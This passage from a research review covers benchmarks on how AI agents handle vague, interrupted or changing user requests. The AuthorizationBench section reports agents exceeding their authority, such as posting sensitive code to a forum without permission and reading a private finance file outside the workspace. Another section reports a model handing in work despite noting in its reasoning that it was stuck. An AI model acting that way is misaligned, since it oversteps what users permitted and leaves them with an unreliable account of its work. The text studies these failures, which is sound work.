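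The training also made the model ask more when it had no need to. On a separate set of tasks, it asked questions on 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but the share of clear tasks it handled without asking fell from 100% to 63%. The test set contains very few clear tasks, so the size of that fall is uncertain, but CIGAsk showed the same tendency.

HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, is closer to real agent work. Its 300 software repair and database query tasks each contain three to five gaps. Many gaps show up only after the agent has started, as when it finds that a query about "quick pit stops" needs a time limit nobody has set. The agent can ask a simulated expert for help, but the expert answers only questions aimed at one of the gaps.

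The benchmark combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were aimed at a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so it can't score well by asking about everything. These are the results for the database tasks, with success measured by pass@3:

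| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On software repair, no model succeeded on more than 9.4% of tasks when it had to ask. These success rates understate how well the models ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass a task. An agent that found three gaps out of four on every task would fail them all. Recall, the share of gaps an agent finds, is a fairer measure. On the database tasks, the two GPT models missed more than three quarters of the gaps.

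When the GPT models failed, they mostly went ahead on a wrong belief without noticing a gap. Opus 4.6 noticed gaps more often but didn't always act on them. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but handed in the work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model received 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant one, and received a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. Both its questions and its success rate improved. Training on database tasks helped with software repair, and vice versa, which suggests that noticing a gap is partly a general skill.

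HiL-Bench also gives a reason to doubt designs like CLARITI's, in which all the questions come first. When Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't look at the database, its recall dropped from 61% to 11%. Likewise, an agent would have to open the shared folder before it could ask about the 2022 draft.

### What goes wrong after the agent decides to ask

Besides asking, the agent has to phrase the question well and use the reply. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests all three steps. It has 516 everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, including ones for shopping, email and payments. Some requests are underspecified, and some require the user's approval under certain conditions. Others turn out to be impossible, such as forwarding an email to an address that doesn't exist. The simulated user knows the answers the agent needs and deflects other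 questions with replies like "Please decide it yourself".

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks, and on 35.7% of those that combined several of these problems. An agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%. It completed 78.1% when it had all the user's answers from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything. The standard for these last two figures is slightly looser, because it doesn't require the agent to have asked every necessary question. So this agent could do most of the tasks when it had the information, but often failed to get it from the user or to use it properly.

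Sometimes the agent never notices the problem, or notices it and invents an answer. Chen and colleagues also describe failures that happen after the agent has rightly decided to ask:

- **Vague questions.** The agent doesn't explain what is blocking it, so the user can't give useful help.
- **Misapplied answers.** It asks several things at once and then loses track of which reply belongs to which question.
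- **Forgotten limits.** It follows the new answer but breaks a requirement from the original request.

Forgetting a limit is the most dangerous of these when a user asks an agent to clear out files. They might write "leave the finance reports alone", later answer the agent's question with "yes, anything before 2024", and find that the agent has deleted the pre-2024 finance reports too.

In failed tasks, the agents had asked only 37% to 40% of the questions they needed to, so missed questions are still a large part of the problem. But asking more often was not enough, and some agents did worse than others that asked fewer questions.

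### The case against asking

Some questions take more time and effort to answer than others. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a formula that adds one point for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it, for instance by looking up the answer. They then had people compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, their judgments of which conversation took more effort matched the formula 75% of the time.

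Without a limit, the customer-service agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them to between one and three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Having the agents check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%, with little further loss in task score.

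That trade-off is worthwhile if the worst outcome is the wrong shirt, but not if the agent had to drop the question about the finance reports. A fixed limit takes no account of how serious a mistake would be, so it works best alongside permission rules that always require approval for deletions. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by exempting confirmations that company policy requires from the limit.

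Approvals can be weakened by approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. In the example, when the agent could only delete the reports or do nothing, asking "May I delete these?" was worth 10.5. Suppose the user approves a quarter of such requests unread. When the user didn't want the reports deleted, the agent would delete them anyway a quarter of the time, at a cost of 100. The expected cost with the question would rise from 9.5 to about 19, and the question would be worth only about 1. If the user approves more than about 28% of requests unread, the agent would do better to leave the folder alone than to ask and act on the reply.

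How often real users do this is uncertain, and a high approval rate alone isn't enough to determine it. The calculation suggests saving approval requests for actions that are hard to undo. If the agent moves files to an archive without asking, the user is more likely to read the one request about a deletion.

Some users also can't answer the agent's questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that people reporting bugs could more plausibly answer questions about something they could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number, than questions about how the software worked internally. In an office, "Should I keep the file called Accounts 2023?" is easier to answer than "What is your retention policy?" If there is a 50% chance that the user knows the answer, the question is worth half as much as one the user can certainly answer. A confident wrong answer can do more harm than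 no answer, because the agent may delete files it would otherwise have left alone.

These experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because their simulated users nearly always know the answer. HiL-Bench excludes any gap that doesn't have a single correct resolution, and AppWorld-UL uses user answers written in advance. These users also don't get tired or annoyed. But they may be harder to deal with than people in one respect, because a strict simulated user gives away nothing about the auditors until the agent asks about them directly, while a real user who reads "Could you provide more context?" might mention them.

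## Experiments in which the user changes the goal late

In the experiments on asking, the simulated user mostly waited for a question, but real users also interrupt. Suppose the agent has spent ten minutes on "Clear out the old reports in the shared folder and tell the team". It has archived some reports, deleted others and emailed the team when the user types "keep anything the auditors need". Even if the agent understands this message perfectly, it may be unable to comply because it has already deleted some of the files.

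### Why requests change during the work

Some late messages correct a slip, as when the user typed 2023 and meant 2022. Others follow a change in circumstances, such as the auditors bringing their visit forward. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, add that users also see partial results and realise that the direction is wrong, that they left out a limit, or that their priorities have shifted. Longer tasks leave more time for any of this to happen.

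Seeing results can also create a preference. Psychologists call such preferences "constructed" because people often have no settled ranking of the options and work out what they want while comparing them. The user who saw the 2019 report on the agent's list and decided that age was the wrong test was constructing a preference in this way.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, sort late messages into three types:

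- **Addition** supplies a new detail or requirement: "Keep anything the auditors need."
- **Revision** corrects something in the request: "I meant reports from before 2022, not 2023."
- **Retraction** removes something from it: "Don't bother telling the team."

Messages of the same type can cause different amounts of trouble depending on when they arrive. An agent can easily obey "Don't bother telling the team" before the email goes out, but it can't obey it afterwards.

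As in the earlier experiments, the researchers below chose the final goal first and then wrote late messages that led to it. Their studies test whether an agent can take in information that arrives late, but not how it copes with a user who is still deciding what they want.

### How quickly missing information loses its value

The researchers behind *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* wanted to know when an answer comes too late to help. They start from a simple model:

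VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of getting a missing piece of information at the start, and VOI(t) is the value of getting it after t actions. The commitment, C(t), measures from 0 to 1 how much of the work already depends on that information. Suppose the auditors need 12 of the reports, and the agent has deleted three of them with no backup. C is then 0.25, so the message about the auditors can save at most three quarters of what it would have saved at the start.

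The model assumes that the agent can't undo committed work. If it had archived the three reports, it could retrieve them, and the message would have lost almost none of its value. The researchers define C as the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. By that definition, an agent whose first action depended on the goal would be fully committed after one step, and telling it the goal would be worthless. The formula makes more sense if C is the share of the whole job that the agent has locked in.

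The researchers expected an agent to commit to a goal quickly, because an early choice of approach shapes everything after it. They expected it to commit to input data more slowly, because only some steps use the data and the agent may find the right source by looking around. They thought that learning of a constraint late might even do harm, because the agent would have to reconcile it with finished work.

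The experiment ran 84 of LHAW's underspecified tasks under seven conditions. The agent got the full instruction, never got the missing information, or got it in a message 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, measured against the number of actions the same model needed with the full instruction. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents had no tool for asking questions. The experiment tested four models, one of them only on MCP-Atlas, with three tries at each task per condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

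The table gives pass@3 for the clearest results:

| Tasks and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Software repair, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
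| Software repair, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Software repair, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, a message about the goal helped nearly as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but no longer helped by 70%. In one task, the user asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without more detail the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV, they wrote CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

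This steep fall doesn't occur in software repair, where goal information supplied at 70% still raised pass@3 from 0.46 to 0.81. MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions and usually have one right approach, so a wrong start uses up much of the run. Code is easy to change, so an agent that has written the wrong function can rewrite it. On the third set of tasks, simulated office work, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, but agents seldom succeeded there even with full instructions.

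The researchers conclude that input information keeps its value for longer, until about halfway, but their figures give this little support. On MCP-Atlas, input information at 30% gained 3 points out of a possible 24, while goal information at the same stage gained 10 out of a possible 40. Input information had therefore lost a larger share of its value by then, and its decline looks gentler mainly because it had less value to lose.

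The abstract also states that any kind of clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking. This is wrong for constraints. In software repair, agents that learned of a constraint at 90% scored 0.68, against 0.56 for those that never learned of it. On MCP-Atlas, the constraint results were also slightly above the baseline, although even the full instruction brought no gain there. The best evidence for harm is the score of 0.25 when agents received clarification about input at 90%, against 0.33 without it, but that is a difference of about two of the 28 task-model pairings.

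When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they rescaled the figures they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors. Despite this risk, users who remember a requirement late should still mention it.

In a separate part of the study, three models worked on office tasks with a tool for asking the user, for 100 sessions each:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
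|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none asked |

The researchers call these sessions "unscripted", but they told the models in the prompt that the task might be missing critical information and to ask for it. The models would presumably have asked less often without that hint, which makes Gemini's rate of zero more striking. The researchers also describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking, which seems harsh because every task had something missing and it asked in only about half of them.

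The researchers conclude that the models asked about goals too late, but they found the early deadline for such questions on MCP-Atlas. They recorded the models' questions on the office tasks, where they found no such deadline. An agent that looks around before asking may be behaving sensibly, as the HiL-Bench results suggested.

### Interrupting an agent on a website

The late messages in the timing study only supplied missing information. Zou and colleagues also tested corrections and withdrawals. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task and type of change, a language model wrote a starting request and a later message that together meant the same as the original task, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand.

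They ran the agent on the starting request alone and counted its actions. Then they replayed that run up to the 60% mark, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The table compares success without the message and with it, both judged against the final request:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
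| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Once the message had arrived, the type of change affected success much less than the choice of model did. Without the message, success rates differed a great deal between types of change, because an agent that misses a correction pursues the wrong thing, whereas one that misses a retraction may still get the right result. For example, if someone asks for the cheapest blue kettle under £50 and then drops the price limit, the answer may well stay the same. Zou and colleagues required every message to change the correct answer, but some probably didn't, since an agent that never saw the retraction still succeeded 30% of the time.

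The success rate was 55%, but it is unclear how many of the failures the interruption caused, because Zou and colleagues report no runs in which the agent had the final request from the start. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for the models even without an interruption. Newer models have since replaced all of the ones tested.

One reported failure does clearly come from the interruption. An agent was comparing walking and driving times from the centre of Pittsburgh to a university there when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a local museum. In the failed run, the agent noted the message but left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the "From" field and had the site recalculate the route before answering. In the shared folder example, an agent would make the same mistake if it replied "Understood,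 I'll keep what the auditors need" and carried on with a list of files drawn up before the message.

Like the map task, InterruptBench's tasks are typically forgiving. Zou and colleagues designed the messages so that they "do not invalidate progress already made", and an agent can correct a form field and press the button again without doing any harm. This may be why Opus 4.5 did better when the message came at 80% of the run (57%) than at 20% (47%), since by then it had learned its way around the site and had lost nothing by waiting. Goals on MCP-Atlas showed the reverse pattern. The paper reports that weaker models did worse with later messages, but its results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

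In other runs, the user interrupted up to three times, each time adding another necessary piece of information. Opus 4.5 scored 5% with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek did no better with three messages than with two. A user with three things to add should still say all three, but can't count on the agent to combine them.

Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, tested agents on 315 tasks in which simulated customers of a bank, airline or shop move from one goal to another. A bank customer, for example, might ask to unlock a card and then to dispute a payment. They count a shift as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 49%.

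An agent that acknowledges a goal may still fail to achieve it. On those tasks, Claude had the highest overall score for the work itself, 70% against 60% for GPT-4o, although it recovered from fewer shifts. The score combines correct actions, following the rules and passing on information, with partial credit. On new shop tasks, 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls counted as redundant, mostly because it looked up the same thing again within a few turns.

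The shifts in AgentChangeBench are also mild. They were fixed in advance, the customer often announced them, and a new goal usually left the old work intact. Unlocking a card, for example, doesn't interfere with disputing a payment. The models tested are also old by now. Even with newer models, a high recovery rate may mean only that the agent is good at acknowledging the new goal.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

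A user can also keep the same goal but mention its details only as they come to mind. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 15 language models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took about 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message.

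One problem concerns a boy who can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. The version split into pieces begins with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and the facts follow one by one. If the melting is mentioned last, a model may already have answered three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour, which leaves a net gain of 12.

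Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their original performance.

To see what kind of loss it was, they ran each conversation ten times and split the result into two measures:

- **Aptitude** is the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, roughly how well the model does when things go well.
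- **Unreliability** is the gap between the 90th percentile and the 10th, roughly the distance between a good run and a bad one.

Aptitude fell by 16%, but unreliability more than doubled. On average, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. The models could still do most of the tasks, but success on any given try depended much more on luck, which is a problem for a user who gets only one try.

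Laban and colleagues trace the problem mainly to models answering too early. A model fills the gaps with assumptions, offers a full solution and keeps building on it even after a new message shows it is wrong. It also gives too much weight to the first and last messages and tends to lose track of those in between. The two reasoning models in the study did no better, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

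Repeating the requirements recovered part of the lost performance. On four of the task types, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once, 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces, and 76.6 when the user then restated everything in a final message. In the last case, the model had all the information it needed, but its own earlier attempts were still in the conversation.

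Newer models do only a little better on this test. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated it on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Laban expects steeper drops when users change their minds. That seems likely, because every early message in these conversations remained true.

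*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same method to 750 questions that need facts from several documents. For some systems, much of the loss appeared as soon as the researchers reworded the question into conversational clues, before they spread it over several messages. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. This drop is much smaller, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, partly because the model that graded the answers wasn't given the tool results from earlier requests.

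The problem also seems fixable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) found that results varied much less between runs when a separate step rewrote the scattered messages as one explicit instruction. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five models to wait until all the information had arrived, then answer as they would have answered the complete request. In the paper's tests, this largely closed the gap between scattered and complete requests, which suggests that answering too early is mostly a habit.

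An agent has a harder time waiting before it acts, because it can't tell when the user has finished giving instructions. The person who typed "Clear out the old reports" thought the request was complete. Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise all the requirements so far and starting a new conversation from that summary. This removes the model's mistaken attempts from its context, but it doesn't restore the files the agent deleted.

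### What the agent can undo

Zhai and colleagues make this difference central to their theory. They divide an agent's state into what it knows, which software can always roll back by cutting the record of the conversation, and what it has done to the world. They then sort actions into four classes by how far the agent can reverse them. Suppose the agent in the shared folder had taken these steps before the message about the auditors:

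| What the agent did | Class | What it can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the folder and read the files' dates | Changes nothing ("idempotent") | Keep the results and use them again |
| Moved 30 reports to an archive the auditors can't open | Reversible | Move back the ones the auditors need |
| Emailed the team that all the old reports had gone | Compensable | Send a correction, though some people will have read the first email |
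| Deleted 12 reports with no backup, two of which the auditors need | Irreversible | Leave ten deletions alone and tell the user about the other two |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the system as well as the action. Deleting a file is reversible if the file goes to a recycle bin, and moving one is irreversible if it overwrites another file of the same name. Whether a step needs undoing depends on the new request. The auditors don't need ten of the deleted reports, so the user probably still wants those gone.

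These definitions imply that an agent can't fully satisfy a new request that conflicts with something irreversible. Zhai and colleagues prove this formally in a few lines. In practice, a more capable model doesn't help, because planning can't recover the two reports. They also define a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's tools that change nothing or can be exactly undone. The office agent has tools for listing, reading, moving, emailing and deleting, so it scores 3 out of 5. The ratio is a crude guide because it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, or for the fact that one deletion can matter more than a hundred moves.

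Their method for handling late messages, the Revision Absorber, works in three steps:

1. It goes through the agent's actions in order and finds the earliest compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new request. A language model judges each possible conflict.
2. It undoes or compensates for what the agent did from that point on. Irreversible actions go to a separate fallback routine.
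3. It cuts the agent's record back to just before the conflict and has the agent make a new plan from there.

If the agent had moved the 30 reports, then sent the email, then deleted the 12, the Absorber would go back to just before the email and send a correction. It wouldn't automatically undo the moves, even for the reports the auditors need, because the search skips reversible actions and the moves came before the conflict. They would be undone only if the new plan included that step.

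Zhai and colleagues tested the method on planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report, each taking 12 to 15 steps with simulated tools. Every late message contradicted something the agent had already done that it could compensate for but not exactly undo. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5:

| What the agent does with the late message | Quality | Earlier actions thrown away |
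|---|---|---|
| Has it from the start, for comparison | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undoes everything and starts again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Uses the Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Adds it to the request and carries on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 1.99 | 0 |

The Absorber did about as well as starting again while discarding far less work. Its advantage over carrying on depended on the type of message. When the message added to the request, carrying on was just as good (3.63 against 3.60). When the message narrowed what the user wanted, carrying on was much worse (1.92 against 2.72), because actions that had been acceptable now went against the request. A message such as "Keep anything the auditors need" narrows the request, even though it adds words to it.

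These results come mainly from one model, DeepSeek-V3. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the Absorber was hardly better than carrying on. Simulated tools also make undoing an action look easier than it is. A real correction email may confuse people who never opened the first one, and a full restart could send several emails.

### Stopping the old plan

Before an agent can repair anything, it has to stop, but the server running the model may still be working on the old plan when the new message arrives. In *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), Zhang, Sharma and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia tested a widely used server program by cancelling 18 requests. Applications still received 170 tokens of the abandoned output because the text was already waiting in a queue.

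Their system, RETIRE, gives each attempt at a task a version number. When the user changes the request, the harness announces a new version, and the server does the following:

1. It immediately blocks all output from the old version, including text already in the queue.
2. It stops the old version's remaining computation at the next safe point.
3. It checks which of the old version's finished computation is still valid. If both versions begin with the same long set of documents, the model doesn't have to process them again.
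4. It starts the new version from there, and frees the old version's memory in the background.

In controlled tests, RETIRE cut the median wait for the new version's first token by 17%. The benefit was larger when changes came in quick succession. One test replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes in a month-long record of a coding agent, when 24 interruptions affected three tasks. The ordinary server delivered more than 40,000 tokens from abandoned versions, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output before the test ended. With RETIRE, the server delivered no abandoned output, and all nine final versions made progress.

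For the shared folder, this could matter in the seconds after the user presses Enter. A tool call is text from the model, so blocking the old version's text could stop a delete command that the harness hasn't yet received. Once the harness has the command, RETIRE can't stop it. The researchers leave actions in the outside world to the software that runs the agent, where something like the Revision Absorber would handle them. But the Absorber can't unsend the email or recover the two reports either.

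Zhai and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce these losses is to change the tools or the order of the work. In the shared folder, the agent could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, and wait to send the email until the user has looked at the result. When the late message arrived, the agent would then only have to move a few files back, and would not need to send a correction. This protects the user only if the message comes before the bin empties. If the bin keeps files for 30 days, a user who remembers the auditors ten minutes later can still get the files back, but a user who clears the folder in December and remembers them in March cannot.

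## Experiments under pressure: impatient users, obstacles and long records

In the experiments so far, the agent mostly had a patient user, working tools and a fairly short conversation. When people delegate real work, the user may be in a hurry, angry or confused about the problem. The agent may run into an obstacle, such as a file it can't find. A long job may also produce so much text that an early instruction gets lost. Researchers have mostly tested these three problems separately, and each leads to rather different failures.

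### Impatient, distracted and confused users

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave agents simulated customers who were difficult in one of four ways. The customers wanted to book trains, hotels and restaurants, or to change airline bookings and shop orders. The table shows how much each behaviour lowered success, as a share of the same model's success with a cooperative customer. The figures are averages over five models and both sets of tasks.

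| Behaviour | How the experiment produces it | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Tangents | The customer adds remarks about unrelated interests, and complains if the agent ignores them | 29% |
| Incomplete messages | A program shortens messages to match terse ones from real users, or cuts them off mid-sentence | 18% |
| Impossible requests | The customer also asks for things the tools can't do, such as a window seat on a train | 12% |
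| Impatience | The customer may urge, threaten or abuse the agent after a failure or delay, and stays cynical from then on | 11% |

Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 21.8% of the airline and shop tasks with cooperative customers, but on 14.7% with customers who wandered off the subject. GPT-4.1 mini was much less affected, and on the booking tasks no single behaviour lowered its success rate by more than five percentage points. But when the same customer wandered off the subject and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. Missing information doesn't explain these falls, because a separate program made sure that every customer eventually supplied everything the agent needed.

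Angry customers made all five models apologise far more often. The agents had only 30 steps per conversation, so each apology left one fewer step for the booking. Small talk caused similar trouble for the weakest model, which tended to ignore it and then had to deal with the complaints. So the step limit explains some of the damage, although a real customer might have given up before 30 steps.

These models are old and mostly small. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, tested newer ones by searching for the kind of user each agent handles worst. A language model reads conversations that went badly, rewrites the simulated user's personality to cause more trouble, and tries again. A check rejects personalities that lower success by making the task invalid. On tasks not used in the search,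 GPT-5.4's average score fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. Across seven agents and four types of task, the median fall was 22.9 points.

Those figures are close to a worst case, because the search kept whatever reduced the agent's performance most. They show that newer agents can still fail with a difficult user, but not how much an ordinary impatient user affects their performance. Xie and colleagues also checked 872 conversations from an earlier benchmark of difficult users, and found that the simulated user had made a serious error in 28% of them. Simulated user errors may therefore have caused some of the failures that such benchmarks count against agents.

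Confused users pose a different problem from angry ones. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had 11 coding agents fix bugs for simulated developers who varied in how clearly they described the problem and whether they offered a cause. In one example, a program exports dates a day early because it converts the time zone twice. A clear and correct user reports that the dates are a day early and asks about the double conversion. A vague and mistaken user writes that the export looks off, that the time zone is fine and that the template must be to blame. Some mistaken users drop their theory when the agent argues against it, while more stubborn ones keep it until the agent produces evidence from a test or the code.

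The simulated developers change their style from one message to the next, and the mix of styles matches 13,530 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. About 24% of those sessions opened with a vague description, but only 2.8% opened with a mistaken cause, so developers who start out confidently wrong seem to be rare, at least among users of this assistant.

Wu and colleagues then ran four agents on 50 tasks, once with users who were always clear and correct and once with the realistic mix. The users could send up to five messages. The score depends on k, the number of turns the agent needed:

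score = (5 + 1 − k) / 5

A bug fixed in the first turn scores 1, one fixed in the fifth scores 0.2, and one never fixed scores 0. (A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half.)

| Agent | Clear and correct users | Realistic users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Three of the four agents did slightly worse with realistic users. GPT-6-Astra needed 2.92 turns on average instead of 2.54. Kimi-K3 did slightly better, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The comparison can't show how much harm a mistaken theory does by itself, because so few of the users had one.

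When an agent fixes a bug badly, the user can complain and get another fix. Over all 72 tasks in the benchmark, GPT-6-Astra had solved 12.5% after one turn and 81.9% after eight. The first figure is low partly because 22 of the tasks contain a second bug that the user mentions only after the agent has fixed the first. A user who is vague about which reports to delete can't rely on later turns in the same way, because the agent may already have deleted the wrong ones.

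### Obstacles and temptations on the way to the goal

Even when the user is calm, an agent may meet something during its work that pushes it beyond what the user asked for. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents give in to such pressure, using a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure.

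In one task, a user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum about it, but hasn't authorised the agent to post from their account. The researchers define finishing as reporting the correct fix and overstepping as posting a reply. The simulated computer lets the agent post, but the task doesn't require it. In the run they describe, the agent posted a forum reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix. A language model judges the two questions separately and marks this run as both finished and out of bounds, though a user who read only the fix would probably have been pleased.

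The benchmark has 14 sources of pressure, 12 of them ordinary and two malicious. These invented examples show what six of them could look like in the shared folder:

| Pressure | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague scope | "Clear out the old reports", with no indication of where to stop |
| Expired instruction | A note from last year, "delete anything over two years old", is still in the agent's memory |
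| Something tempting nearby | A cluttered photo folder sits next to the reports |
| Slow official route | Archiving takes a form for each file, while deleting takes one command |
| Persuasion | A colleague with no say in the matter writes that nobody will miss the finance files |
| Forged permission (malicious) | Someone has planted a fake approval to delete everything |

Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate was lowest, at 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol with high effort in OpenAI's harness, and highest, at 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 with high effort in the same harness. The agents finished the task in 92% of runs and overstepped in 19.1% of those, almost the same as the overall rate.

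Some agents overstepped their bounds and still didn't finish the task. One task asked for this quarter's target figure, which the agent was supposed to find in its own workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running programs, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps. When an obstacle keeps an agent from finding what it needs, the agent may keep widening its search.

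Every task comes from a case in which an agent had overstepped, or from a variation on one, and each contains a pressure to do it again. The rate for everyday requests could therefore be much lower than the 19.2% measured here, and Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. The researchers also kept anything that would reveal the limit out of the agent's materials, so the 19.2% mostly measures how well agents infer unstated limits and is weak evidence of how often they break an explicit ban. "Consult the forum" could even be read as permission to ask a question there.

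In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, compared with 17.6% under malicious text. One plausible reason is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, while a helpful colleague or an outdated note gives them no reason for suspicion.

The stakes made little difference to how often agents overstepped. In another 91 pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be due to chance. In UnderSpecBench, agents' behavior also varied little with how far a mistake would spread.

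Extra reasoning didn't help on average either, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But the effect differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9% when it reasoned more, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. More reasoning may help an agent notice a limit or find a reason to go ahead despite it.

The agents could ask the user questions, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may not be the cause, however, because some tasks may make the limit more obvious, which would make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

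The timing of the questions also matters. In 68% of the runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, its first question came after its first forbidden act, when an answer could only limit the damage.

A single run can also make an agent look safer than it is. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. 75.7% of individual runs finished within bounds, but only 63.6% of the pairings of task and agent did so all three times.

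### Instructions that drop out of the record

When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses, like Codex, shorten it, usually by having a model write a summary. This step, called compaction, adds another problem to long jobs, because the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless it can find it somewhere else.

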